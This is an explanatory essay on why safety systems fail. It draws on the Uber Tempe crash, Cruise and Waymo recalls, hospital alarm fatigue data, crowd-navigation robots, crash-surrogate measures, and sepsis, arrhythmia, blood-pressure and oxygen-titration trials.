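A self-driving car has to locate other road users and predict where they will go. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path.

The software estimated an object's movement partly from its earlier positions. It also assigned each object to a class, such as vehicle or bicycle, and gave some classes a likely goal, such as continuing along the lane. It discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's class changed. The final report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists the software's output at each moment. The distances below are calculated from the car's recorded speed and rounded to the nearest five metres.

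| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | True distance to the point of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 110 m |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | 100 m |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 75 m |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 50 m |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 25 m |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 20 m |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. With no predicted collision to measure to, the margin was in effect infinite while the true distance shrank from 110 metres to less than 30. None of the available predictions had her walking across the road. The NTSB notes that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software might still have predicted her path from her measured speed, but only if it had kept classifying her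 as a pedestrian, which it never did.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could still have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact. When the software recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop in time. The software then held back the brakes for one more second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms.

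Uber relied on a human operator to catch such errors. She was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB found that her distraction by her phone was the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's safety practices contributing. That finding is about who should have prevented the death. The sensors had no recorded fault, and a program that compared the pedestrian's successive positions, however it classified her, would have shown her moving toward the car's lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

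### The Cruise bus and the Waymo pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it.

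Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* puts the impact at about 10 mph, with no injuries. Cruise doesn't give the gap the software predicted, but an example shows how the error grows. Suppose the car is 15 metres behind the bus, both travelling at 10 m/s, when the bus starts to brake at 2 m/s². Software that expects the bus to keep its speed predicts that the gap will still be 15 metres three seconds later. The true gap would be 6 metres, closing at 6 m/s, which gives a TTC of one second.

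The software's model of an articulated bus was more detailed than a plain box, but in this crash it did worse than a box would have. The rear of the bus was in full view, and its measured speed would have been enough to trigger the brakes. Cruise had introduced the faulty behaviour in a software release ten weeks earlier and corrected it within two days of the crash.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in a centre turn lane in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a driverless Waymo car approaching from behind mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to the lasting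 mismatch between the directions the tow truck and the pickup were facing.

Waymo does not publish the path that its software predicted or the distances involved. One plausible error is that the software predicted the pickup would move in the direction it pointed. If the pickup was moving at 10 metres per second and pointed 15 degrees away from its real course, its predicted position after two seconds would be about 5 metres too far to one side, more than the width of a lane. The software would then predict an empty lane when the true sideways clearance was zero.

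### Checking the input before trusting the margin

A second sensor helps only if it fails for different reasons and the system uses what it measures. The second Waymo car could not serve as a check on the first because both ran the same software and made the same mistake. Uber's car had a second sensor, a radar, which estimated the woman's speed 5.6 seconds before impact. But when the laser scanner detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no known speed. An arterial blood sample is a good check on an oximeter because it does not depend on light passing through skin. An electrode on the baby's scalp is usually a good check on the ultrasound sensor, although it can pick up the mother's heartbeat after a baby has died.

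A separate test should confirm that the signal comes from the right source. Manufacturers of CTG monitors recommend confirming that the baby is alive by other means, such as an ultrasound scan, before monitoring starts. After that, the monitor can compare the baby's heart rate with the mother's, provided it allows for any delay between the two and also flags a fetal rate close to twice the mother's. Whoever installs the monitor should deliberately feed the mother's pulse into both channels to check whether the alarm sounds and whether staff know what it means.

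For a car, the equivalent is to compare each prediction with the next measurement. If the software predicts that a bus will keep moving at 10 metres per second and the sensors show it slowing to 8 and then 6, the car should discard the prediction and brake for the measured speed. Engineers can test for the Tempe failure by replaying a recording of a pedestrian and changing the pedestrian's label every half second. The label changes should not affect the estimated speed. The same test would work for other labels that determine the car's response, such as the side impact that the Cruise software inferred when the car had hit a pedestrian head-on.

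Owners also need to know the error for each group of patients and each type of object, because an average can hide a severe failure in a small group. Suppose a car mispredicts one in 1,000 ordinary vehicles and half of all vehicles towed at an angle, and that one in a million vehicles it encounters is towed this way. The overall error rate is 0.1% with or without the towed vehicles. In June 2024, after the towed-pickup fix, Waymo issued another recall because its cars could fail to avoid "a pole or similar object", according to NHTSA (2024). A separate score for poles could have shown that weakness. For patients, owners need the share of dangerous cases that the device misses at the threshold in use, listed by measured skin tone.

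Small groups need deliberate testing because ordinary use provides too few examples of them. If a car makes no errors when passing 30 vehicles that are being towed at an angle, its true error rate for them could still be as high as 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 error-free encounters, most of which engineers would have to stage or simulate.

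## Setting the threshold and testing it against outcomes

Even when the formula is right and the sensor is accurate, someone has to choose the value at which the system acts. A more sensitive threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more safe ones. The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common the danger is, which the designer can't control.

### Why most alarms are false

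Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and an alarm catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 16 patients correctly and 98 by mistake, so only 14% of its 114 alarms are correct. Stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

The table adds a stricter and a more sensitive threshold for the same imaginary alarm.

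| Threshold | Deteriorating patients caught | Stable patients flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Sensitive | 95% | 30% | 19 | 294 | 6% |

The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a hospital will accept up to 50 unnecessary visits to find one deteriorating patient. It should choose the middle threshold, because the sensitive one finds only 3 more patients and adds 196 false alarms, or about 65 for each extra patient. The sensitive threshold averages only about 15 false alarms for each patient found, but that average includes the patients the middle threshold already finds. Anyone setting a threshold should therefore look at what each step adds as well as the overall average.

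A rate of 20 in 1,000 is realistic. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (Gim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of intensive care admissions that involve a cardiac arrest at 2–3%. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration*, 68 of 1,529 monitored ward patients (4.4%) died, had emergency surgery or moved to intensive care. At a rate of 4.4%, 27% of the alarms at the middle threshold would be true instead of 14%, with no change to the alarm itself. A hospital therefore can't rely on the share of true alarms that another hospital reports.

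These examples also involve only one decision per patient. A bedside monitor that calculates a new heart rate every two seconds makes 43,200 decisions a day. If one reading in 1,000 wrongly crossed the alarm threshold, each patient would have about 43 false alarms a day.

### Alarm fatigue

The hospital's calculation gave every false alarm the same weight. But false alarms make staff less likely to respond to true ones (alarm fatigue), so past some point a more sensitive threshold can increase misses as well as false alarms. In one case reported in the press in 2010, a monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

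Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) describe that case in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They recorded every monitor alarm for 31 days in five intensive care units in San Francisco, which treated 461 patients during the study. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

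Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient caused 5,725 of these alarms, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Another patient's alarm threshold was badly placed. The hospital had lowered the upper limit for heart rate from the manufacturer's default of 150 beats per minute to 130, and this patient had a lasting irregular rhythm with an average rate of 130 to 135. The reading kept crossing the limit, which set off 15,433 high-heart-rate alarms in six days. The irregular rhythm itself set off about as many again. Drew and colleagues note that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 for this patient. A designer can also reduce repeated alarms by making the alarm start at 130 but reset only when the rate falls below, say, 120.

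Some true alarms were not useful either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. A 30-second delay would have removed the other 156 alarms, but staff would have learned of the 12 long episodes, all of them life-threatening, half a minute later. A delay is better suited to alarms for reduced blood supply to the heart, because the criterion for that condition requires a change lasting at least a minute, and 91% of those alarms ended sooner.

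General Electric, which made the monitors, paid for the study, although the researchers owned the data. Like the review of ward alerts described earlier, the study could not detect misses.

Newer counts are still high. Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units*, found about 122 alarms per bed per day in two standard units in Berlin and 151 in two temporary Covid units. These figures aren't evidence of improvement since 2013, because the two teams counted different kinds of alarm on different equipment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* cites earlier research in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms required any action.

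The effect of all this on staff response times is harder to measure. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, such as a loose electrode. Staff typically confirmed the most serious alarms in 11 seconds, and took only one second longer when there were 128 more alarms per hour. For less serious alarms, fewer than five extra alarms per hour were associated with the same one-second delay. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms and let the others wait. Hours with more alarms also have more work of every other kind, so the alarms may not cause the delay.

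Because alarms take up staff attention, it makes sense to compare two measures at the same number of alarms. Gim and colleagues did this for NEWS2 and a learned score for cardiac arrest. When set to produce no more alarms than NEWS2 does at a threshold of 7, the learned score flagged a larger share of the moments in the 12 hours before an arrest, by 37 percentage points. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the learned score. The learned score first crossed its threshold a median of 72 hours before the arrest, so for many patients the alarm had been on for days. Staff can use an alarm like that to identify very sick patients, but not to decide when to act.

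### Robots that freeze

A robot that must respond to every false alarm may be unable to move. Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*, which deals with robots that travel through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

A robot half a metre wide that must keep half a metre away from everyone needs a gap of 1.5 metres to pass between two people. If people half a metre wide stand in an even grid, the gaps are that wide only when there is at most one person per four square metres. With one person per square metre, the gaps shrink to half a metre, and the robot would fit with no clearance.

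Predicting where people might move makes the gaps smaller still. If each person could move a metre in any direction in the next second, a cautious planner treats them as an obstacle 2.5 metres across. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how such predictions together block every possible movement. More accurate predictions would help, but the paper cites arguments that a robot could freeze even if it knew everyone's path exactly. People get through dense crowds because others make room for them, and a planner that treats each person's path as fixed can't account for this.

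It is therefore better to change the assumption about what other people will do than to lower the threshold. In the trials in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, a planner that modelled cooperation performed about as well as people steering the robot remotely, at densities near one person per square metre. A planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

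A robot that expects people to step aside may hit someone who is looking at a phone, so it still needs a short-range stop that doesn't depend on cooperation. Designers under pressure to reduce false alarms may weaken that stop, as Uber did when it added a one-second delay before emergency braking.

### Testing driving measures on 2,591 events

A designer can only weigh misses against false alarms after counting both. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) counted both for several driving measures in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, one of the largest recent tests of its kind. They used recordings from more than 3,300 cars that volunteers drove in six US states between 2010 and 2013. They counted misses among 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes, in which someone had to brake or swerve quickly to avoid a collision. They counted false alarms in 3,777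 periods when the cars were near other road users but in no danger.

The team compared four hand-written measures with their own learned measure, the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM). GSSM first uses a neural network to predict the range of distances that drivers normally keep in a given context, such as the speeds and directions of both vehicles. The network learns this from ordinary driving, without examples of crashes.

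GSSM then compares the current distance with that range. Let P be the probability that drivers in the same context would keep a larger distance. The score is

M = log₁₀(ln 0.5 / ln P)

The fraction inside the brackets is the number of similar encounters in which the current distance would have an even chance of being the smallest. If half of drivers would keep a larger distance, the number is 1 and the score is 0. If 99% would, the number is 69 and the score is 1.8. At 99.9%, the number is 693 and the score is 2.8. One threshold the team used, 2.52, corresponds to about 331 encounters, so it flags distances when about 99.8% of drivers would keep a larger one.

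The table gives the results. Recall is the share of dangerous events that a measure catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are true. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes precision across all thresholds. A perfect measure scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.41 because 41% of the test cases were dangerous. Warning time is the median time between the alarm and the crash or closest approach, with each measure set to the threshold that best balances precision and recall.

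| Measure | What it uses | Area under curve | Precision at 90% recall | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM (learned) | How unusual the distance is | 0.900 | 81% | 2.60 s |
| Emergency index | Evasive effort needed | 0.842 | 54% | 2.26 s |
| Anticipated collision time | Shortest distance divided by closing speed | 0.824 | 80% | 2.78 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | Smaller of the lengthwise and sideways TTC | 0.818 | 67% | 2.83 s |
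| Time advantage | Predicted post-encroachment time | 0.700 | 64% | 1.73 s |

GSSM was the most accurate overall, even though the team trained this version on lane changes that drones had filmed over German motorways. At 90% recall, however, it was only about two percentage points more precise than anticipated collision time, a one-line formula. Two-dimensional TTC and anticipated collision time also warned slightly earlier than GSSM at their own best thresholds, but GSSM warned earlier when Jiao and colleagues compared the measures at equal accuracy.

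The type of encounter matters more. In rear-end events, which made up 69% of the total, the emergency index had a larger area under the curve than GSSM (0.911 against 0.858), though GSSM was still the most precise at 90% recall. In the 93 events with crossing or turning vehicles, two-dimensional TTC didn't reach 80% recall at any threshold, which fits TTC's weakness at junctions. GSSM reached 90% recall in these events with 73% precision. However, the comparison by type used a version of GSSM that also took weather, road surface, lighting and the last 2.5 seconds of movement as inputs. The hand-written measures lacked this information, which may account for part of GSSM's advantage.

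Precision would also be far lower on the road, for the same reason that most of the hospital's alarms were false. A precision of 81% at 90% recall in this test implies that GSSM wrongly flagged about 14% of the safe periods. If one encounter in 1,000 were dangerous, 100,000 encounters would produce 90 true alarms and about 14,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be true. A warning system would need a much stricter threshold, which would make it miss more events.

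The test has other weaknesses. Only 4% of the events were crashes, so it mainly shows how well the measures detect near-crashes. The recordings also don't identify which road user caused the danger. The team decided this by a vote among the same measures it was testing and dropped events where the result wasn't clear enough, which helped cut the set from 4,875 events to 2,591. Versions of GSSM outnumbered the hand-written measures in the vote. Selecting events this way probably made the remaining ones easier for all the measures, and may have favoured GSSM. A fairer test would have people identify the other road user from video without seeing any scores.

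GSSM still depends on distance. It assumes that, in a given context, being closer is always more dangerous, and it treats common behaviour as safe. If most drivers on a motorway follow two metres apart at 30 metres per second, the two tailgating cars from the earlier example would get an ordinary score. Jiao and colleagues call for data from more driving cultures and acknowledge that GSSM leaves out how severe a collision would be.

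### From near misses to severe crashes

Severity matters because some types of near miss lead to serious harm more often than others. Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment*, calculated the ratio of near-crashes to severe crashes from the same US driving study. There were about 16 near-crashes for each severe crash when a car turned across another's path, and 115 in rear-end conflicts.

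Adding rear-end and turning near-crashes together can give the wrong answer. Suppose a fleet has 1,150 rear-end near-crashes and 160 in turns, which correspond to 10 severe crashes of each type. New software halves the rear-end near-crashes and doubles those in turns.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end near-crashes | 1,150 | 575 | −50% |
| Turning near-crashes | 160 | 320 | +100% |
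| All near-crashes | 1,310 | 895 | −32% |
| Expected severe crashes | 20 | 25 | +25% |

Anyone who looked only at the total number of near-crashes would approve software that hurts more people. Bärgman and colleagues recommend a separate multiplier for each type of near-crash, so here one in a turn would count as about seven rear-end ones. The overall scores in the GSSM test have the same problem because they mostly reflect rear-end events.

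Multipliers are accurate only if new software prevents near-crashes and severe crashes in equal proportion. Bärgman and colleagues warn that it may not, and that it could even reduce near-crashes but increase the number of severe crashes. For example, software that brakes smoothly for every vehicle it recognizes would have few near-crashes, but it might hit an unrecognized vehicle at full speed.

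Extreme-value methods estimate the number of crashes from near misses. An analyst divides the recordings into blocks of, for example, an hour, takes the lowest TTC in each block, and fits a curve to these values. The analyst then extends the curve beyond the data to a TTC of zero, which is a crash. Another version uses every TTC below a chosen threshold instead of one per block. These methods improve on a plain count of near misses because they give the probability of a crash, even before any crash has happened.

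For the method that uses blocks, the probability of a crash in one block is

1 − exp(−(1 + ξ·μ/σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here μ is a typical lowest TTC, σ is how much it varies, and ξ is the shape of the curve's tail. If μ is 2 seconds and σ is 0.4 seconds, the crash probability per block is about 0.1% when ξ is −0.1 and 1.7% when ξ is +0.1. This difference in ξ changes the predicted number of crashes by a factor of about 18, but it can be hard to detect in a few weeks of recordings. Analysts should therefore report the whole range of estimates that fits their data.

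Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near-misses to real-time COR*, applied the method to 28 locations along a boulevard in Miami. They represented each vehicle as a rectangle with its real length and width instead of the usual circle, and included near misses with kerbs and barriers. Their model scored between 0.75 and 0.89 at telling higher risk from lower risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score measures ranking, so a model could score well and still predict ten times too many crashes.

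The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible when two attentive drivers misjudge a gap, but less so when nobody reacts. Before the Tempe crash, for example, the Uber car's own margins would have given little warning.

### Counting injuries directly

Once a fleet has driven far enough, its operator can measure harm directly. Waymo publishes crash data for its cars, which had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 estimated for human drivers in the same places. They also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

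The human figure comes from police records for the same areas, adjusted for where in each city the cars drive. Waymo also raises it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This correction favours the company, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag inflated needed no correction, and they were also 82% less frequent.

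The reduction varied by type of crash. Injury-causing collisions between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15. Rear-end collisions with injuries fell by only 48%, from an expected 169 to 88. These figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they include human drivers hitting a Waymo car from behind. Unnecessary braking could cause some of these crashes, so false alarms could show up in the outcome data as rear-end collisions.

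An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found broadly similar results. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study covered about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. In Austin, however, the Waymo cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they run to mid-2026 and leave out crashes that only damaged property.

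This much data makes it hard to doubt that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than the average driver on the streets where they operate. The comparison excludes motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the result doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet, as Waymo acknowledges. Anis and colleagues give the US average as 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven would be about 3.4, or 1.7 for a fleet with half the risk. Chance could easily hide that difference, and a fleet no safer than average would still have a 3% chance of no deaths.

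Outcome data also describe the whole system, so they can't show whether a particular threshold is right. Testing that requires varying the threshold and comparing the results, as the MADIT-RIT trial did with implanted defibrillators. A car company could do the same by running two braking thresholds in different parts of its fleet, but only if it had good reason to think both were safe.

New software also makes crash rates harder to interpret, because Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. After one million miles, the company would expect about one crash either way. It would need roughly 15 million miles to have a good chance of noticing the increase, and by then there would have been about 20 injury crashes instead of 10. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so this could take several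 weeks, and a smaller fleet might need years. The company therefore uses separate tests to decide whether a release is safe enough to launch, and treats the crash record as a later check on those tests.

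## Holding a patient to a target range

When a reading leaves its band, staff usually look for the cause. They can also treat the reading itself, for example with a drug that slows a fast heart. Using the band as a target in this way assumes that moving the reading also reduces the danger. A reading can be an excellent warning sign even if changing it doesn't make the patient safer.

### Predicting harm and causing it

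Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients with an infection, and half of them are severely ill. Of the severely ill, 60% die and 80% have a fast heart rate. Of the others, 10% die and 20% have a fast heart rate. Within each group, heart rate makes no difference to who dies.

Of the 100 patients with a fast heart rate, 50 die, compared with 20 of the other 100. Heart rate is therefore a useful warning sign. But if a drug did nothing except slow every heart to normal, 70 patients would still die, and staff could no longer use heart rate to find the sickest patients.

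This is one of several ways a fast heart rate can be associated with a higher risk of death. In the table, an arrow means "causes".

| What causes what | Effect of forcing the heart rate down |
|---|---|
| Illness → fast heart rate; separately, illness → death | No change in deaths |
| Illness → fast heart rate → death | Fewer deaths |
| Illness → weak heartbeat → fast heart rate → enough blood flow to survive | More deaths |

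Hospital records can look the same in all three cases, with more deaths among patients whose hearts beat fast. Telling the cases apart usually takes a trial in which doctors use a drug to change patients' heart rates and then count deaths. Even then, the drug may cause harm unrelated to heart rate.

### Slowing the heart in septic shock

In septic shock, an infection lowers blood pressure so far that patients need a drug such as norepinephrine to raise it. Nearly all of them have a fast heart rate, and *Treatment of supraventricular arrhythmias in critical care patients with sepsis* gives two possible reasons. The heart may be compensating for pumping too little blood with each beat, or stress hormones may be overstimulating it, which can injure the heart muscle and increase its need for oxygen.

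Suppose the heart of a patient in shock pumps 50 millilitres per beat at 115 beats per minute, or 5.75 litres per minute, and a beta-blocker slows it to 90 beats per minute. A slower heart has more time to fill, so each beat may pump more. The output stays the same if each beat now pumps 64 millilitres, but falls by 22% to 4.5 litres per minute if each beat still pumps 50.

In *Effect of Heart Rate Control With Esmolol on Hemodynamic and Clinical Outcomes*, Morelli, Ertmer and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 154 patients with a heart rate of 95 or more in one intensive care unit in Rome to usual care alone or usual care plus esmolol, a short-acting beta-blocker. Doctors adjusted the dose to keep the heart rate between 80 and 94, and succeeded in every patient on esmolol. Within 28 days, 49.4% of the patients on esmolol had died, compared with 80.5% of those under usual care alone.

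Morelli and colleagues chose the limit of 95 because intensive care patients whose heart rates stayed above it had more heart complications. That shows only that a fast heart rate predicts harm. The researchers called the limit arbitrary and warned that the large difference in deaths, which was not the trial's main outcome, could be due to chance or unknown factors.

Two later trials used the same band with landiolol, a beta-blocker that acts more selectively on the heart. *Landiolol and Organ Failure in Patients With Septic Shock* (Whitehouse, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) reports STRESS-L, which ran in 40 British intensive care units. The sponsor stopped it after 126 of a planned 340 patients because the monitoring committee saw possible harm and little prospect of benefit. *Landiolol for heart rate control in patients with septic shock* (Rehberg, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reports Landi-SEP,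 which enrolled 196 patients at 20 sites in seven European countries.

An earlier Japanese trial, J-Land 3S, used a wider target range and included patients with sepsis who were not in shock. *Impact of patient characteristics on the efficacy and safety of landiolol* reports the trial's death rates.

| Trial | Drug | Target (beats per minute) | Patients | Deaths within 28 days, with drug | Deaths within 28 days, without |
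|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morelli and colleagues | Esmolol | 80–94 | 154 | 49.4% | 80.5% |
| J-Land 3S | Landiolol | 60–94 | 150 | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| STRESS-L | Landiolol | 80–94 | 126 | 37.1% | 25.4% |
| Landi-SEP | Landiolol | 80–94 | 196 | 43.9% | 40.2% |

### Why the trials disagree

Across the three trials that enrolled only patients in septic shock, death rates varied by about 12 percentage points in the beta-blocker groups and by 55 in the control groups, so much of the disagreement between the trials comes from the control groups. Whitehouse and colleagues cite typical death rates of around 40% for septic shock. The rate in Morelli's control group was twice that, and the rate in the STRESS-L control group was much lower, which Whitehouse and colleagues can't explain. Landi-SEP's control group had a death rate close to the typical one, and that trial found almost no difference in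 deaths between patients who received a beta-blocker and those who didn't.

Chance could also account for much of the difference in deaths in STRESS-L. The 95% confidence interval runs from a death rate 4.4 percentage points lower with landiolol to one 27.8 points higher.

The trials also treated different patients. Morelli and colleagues measured blood flow through a catheter in the artery to the lungs. They enrolled only patients whose blood still carried plenty of oxygen back to the heart after a day of treatment, which probably excluded many who depended on a fast heart rate. If oxygen delivery later became inadequate, they could give levosimendan, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, and about half the patients on esmolol received it.

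STRESS-L left this kind of monitoring to each hospital's doctors. Its patients on landiolol had blood pressure 2.7 mm Hg lower on average than the control group, although they received more norepinephrine. They also tended to have more lactate in their blood, which can mean that tissues are short of oxygen. One would expect these changes if some of the hearts had been compensating.

Doctors in Landi-SEP were supposed to exclude patients whose fast heart rate was compensatory, but there is no agreed test for this. Rehberg and colleagues think some of these patients were enrolled anyway. They also suspect that when blood pressure dropped, doctors trying to keep the heart rate in the target range tended to give more norepinephrine instead of less landiolol. If so, the target led doctors to treat a side effect of landiolol when they could have reduced the dose.

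The main outcome in Landi-SEP was whether the heart rate reached the target range and stayed there during the first day without an increase in norepinephrine or similar drugs. Landiolol succeeded by this standard, with 39.8% of patients achieving the outcome compared with 23.5% of the control group. But 43 patients died with landiolol and 39 without it. When a trial's main outcome is the number being controlled, the trial can succeed without helping patients. Rehberg and colleagues still advise against strict heart-rate control for septic shock patients in general, and this advice carries some weight because the trial's sponsor sells landiolol and employs several of them.

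Esmolol may simply be the better drug. Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, describes an analysis of eight trials with 916 patients in which the hazard ratio for death, compared with standard care, was 0.47 for esmolol and 1.14 for landiolol. *Esmolol or Landiolol for mortality of patients with sepsis* (Tran, 2026) reports a similar analysis in which patients on landiolol were 57% more likely to die than those on esmolol, but rates the certainty as low. Both analyses compare the drugs across separate trials, so differences in patients and care could also explain the results.

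The evidence on landiolol alone does not support routine use. *Efficacy and Safety of Landiolol in the Treatment of Tachycardia* combines the three landiolol trials. After 96 hours, heart rates were 6.4 beats per minute lower with the drug, but the risk of death was 1.07 times that of the control groups (confidence interval 0.72 to 1.58). Germany's *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025) advises against routinely using beta-blockers to lower the heart rate in septic shock.

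Researchers are now trying to find the patients who would benefit. Syfrah, a site that copies trial registrations, lists a planned esmolol trial that will first screen its 100 participants' hearts with ultrasound. Another trial gives landiolol only to patients whose hearts contract unusually strongly, according to DecenTrialz. Selecting patients makes more sense than adjusting the target range, because the same heart rate can be harmful in one patient and necessary in another.

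### Suppressing extra heartbeats

In the sepsis trials, slowing the heart may have harmed some patients who needed a fast heart rate, whereas in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the drugs themselves appear to have caused the harm.

After a heart attack, people often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors commonly prescribed drugs to suppress these beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the results of a trial of two of these drugs.

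Each patient first took a drug for a trial period. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main comparison, so the researchers knew that a drug could suppress extra beats in these patients. They randomly assigned 1,498 of them to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

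The usual explanation is that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, and in muscle damaged by a heart attack, a slowed signal can circle back and start a fatal rhythm. The extra beats were probably in large part a sign of the damage, and suppressing them did not repair it. A third drug, moricizine, seemed safer, so the trial continued with it. During the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

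A doctor following one patient at a time would have seen the extra beats disappear and concluded that the drug was working. If the patient later died, the heart attack would have been an obvious explanation. The harm became visible only when researchers compared deaths between large groups of patients.

### Lowering blood pressure

Controlling a measured quantity helps when that quantity is one of the causes of harm. High blood pressure strains the heart and damages blood vessels over many years. In *A Randomized Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control*, the SPRINT Research Group (2015) assigned 9,361 adults at increased risk of heart disease to a systolic target below 120 or below 140 mm Hg. After about three years, 155 people in the lower-target group had died, compared with 210 in the other.

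Even before SPRINT, the evidence for lowering blood pressure was much stronger than the evidence for suppressing extra beats had been. Several types of drug that lower blood pressure in quite different ways, such as by removing salt and water or by relaxing the vessel walls, also prevent strokes and heart attacks. So many unrelated drugs would be unlikely to have this effect if high pressure were only a sign of disease. The benefit also grows with the size of the reduction. A 2021 analysis of 48 trials by the Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration found about 10% fewer major cardiovascular events for each 5 mm Hg reduction.

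Knowing that high blood pressure causes harm is a reason to lower it, but only patient outcomes can show how far to lower it. The lower target in SPRINT caused more fainting and kidney injury, and ACCORD, an earlier trial of the same two targets in 4,733 people with diabetes, found no clear reduction in its main outcome.

### A machine that adjusts oxygen

Low oxygen saturation can damage organs directly, so it is a better candidate for control than heart rate in septic shock. Staff usually adjust a patient's oxygen by hand, and hours can pass between checks. The SAVE-O2 AI trial tested a machine that adjusts the oxygen continuously.

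Critical Care Reviews' *Autonomous Oxygen Titration for Maintaining Normoxemia in Acutely Ill Adults* (2026) summarizes the trial, which covered 300 adults at four American hospitals. The patients were receiving 1 to 10 litres of oxygen per minute because of lung illness, injury, burns or surgical conditions. In one group, a device called the O2matic PRO100 read an oximeter and adjusted the flow between 0 and 15 litres per minute, aiming for a saturation of 92–94%. For the trial's results, 90–96% counted as in range. In the other group, staff adjusted the flow by hand toward the same target, typically checking every four to eight hours on ordinary wards. They received a reminder of the target at least once a day.

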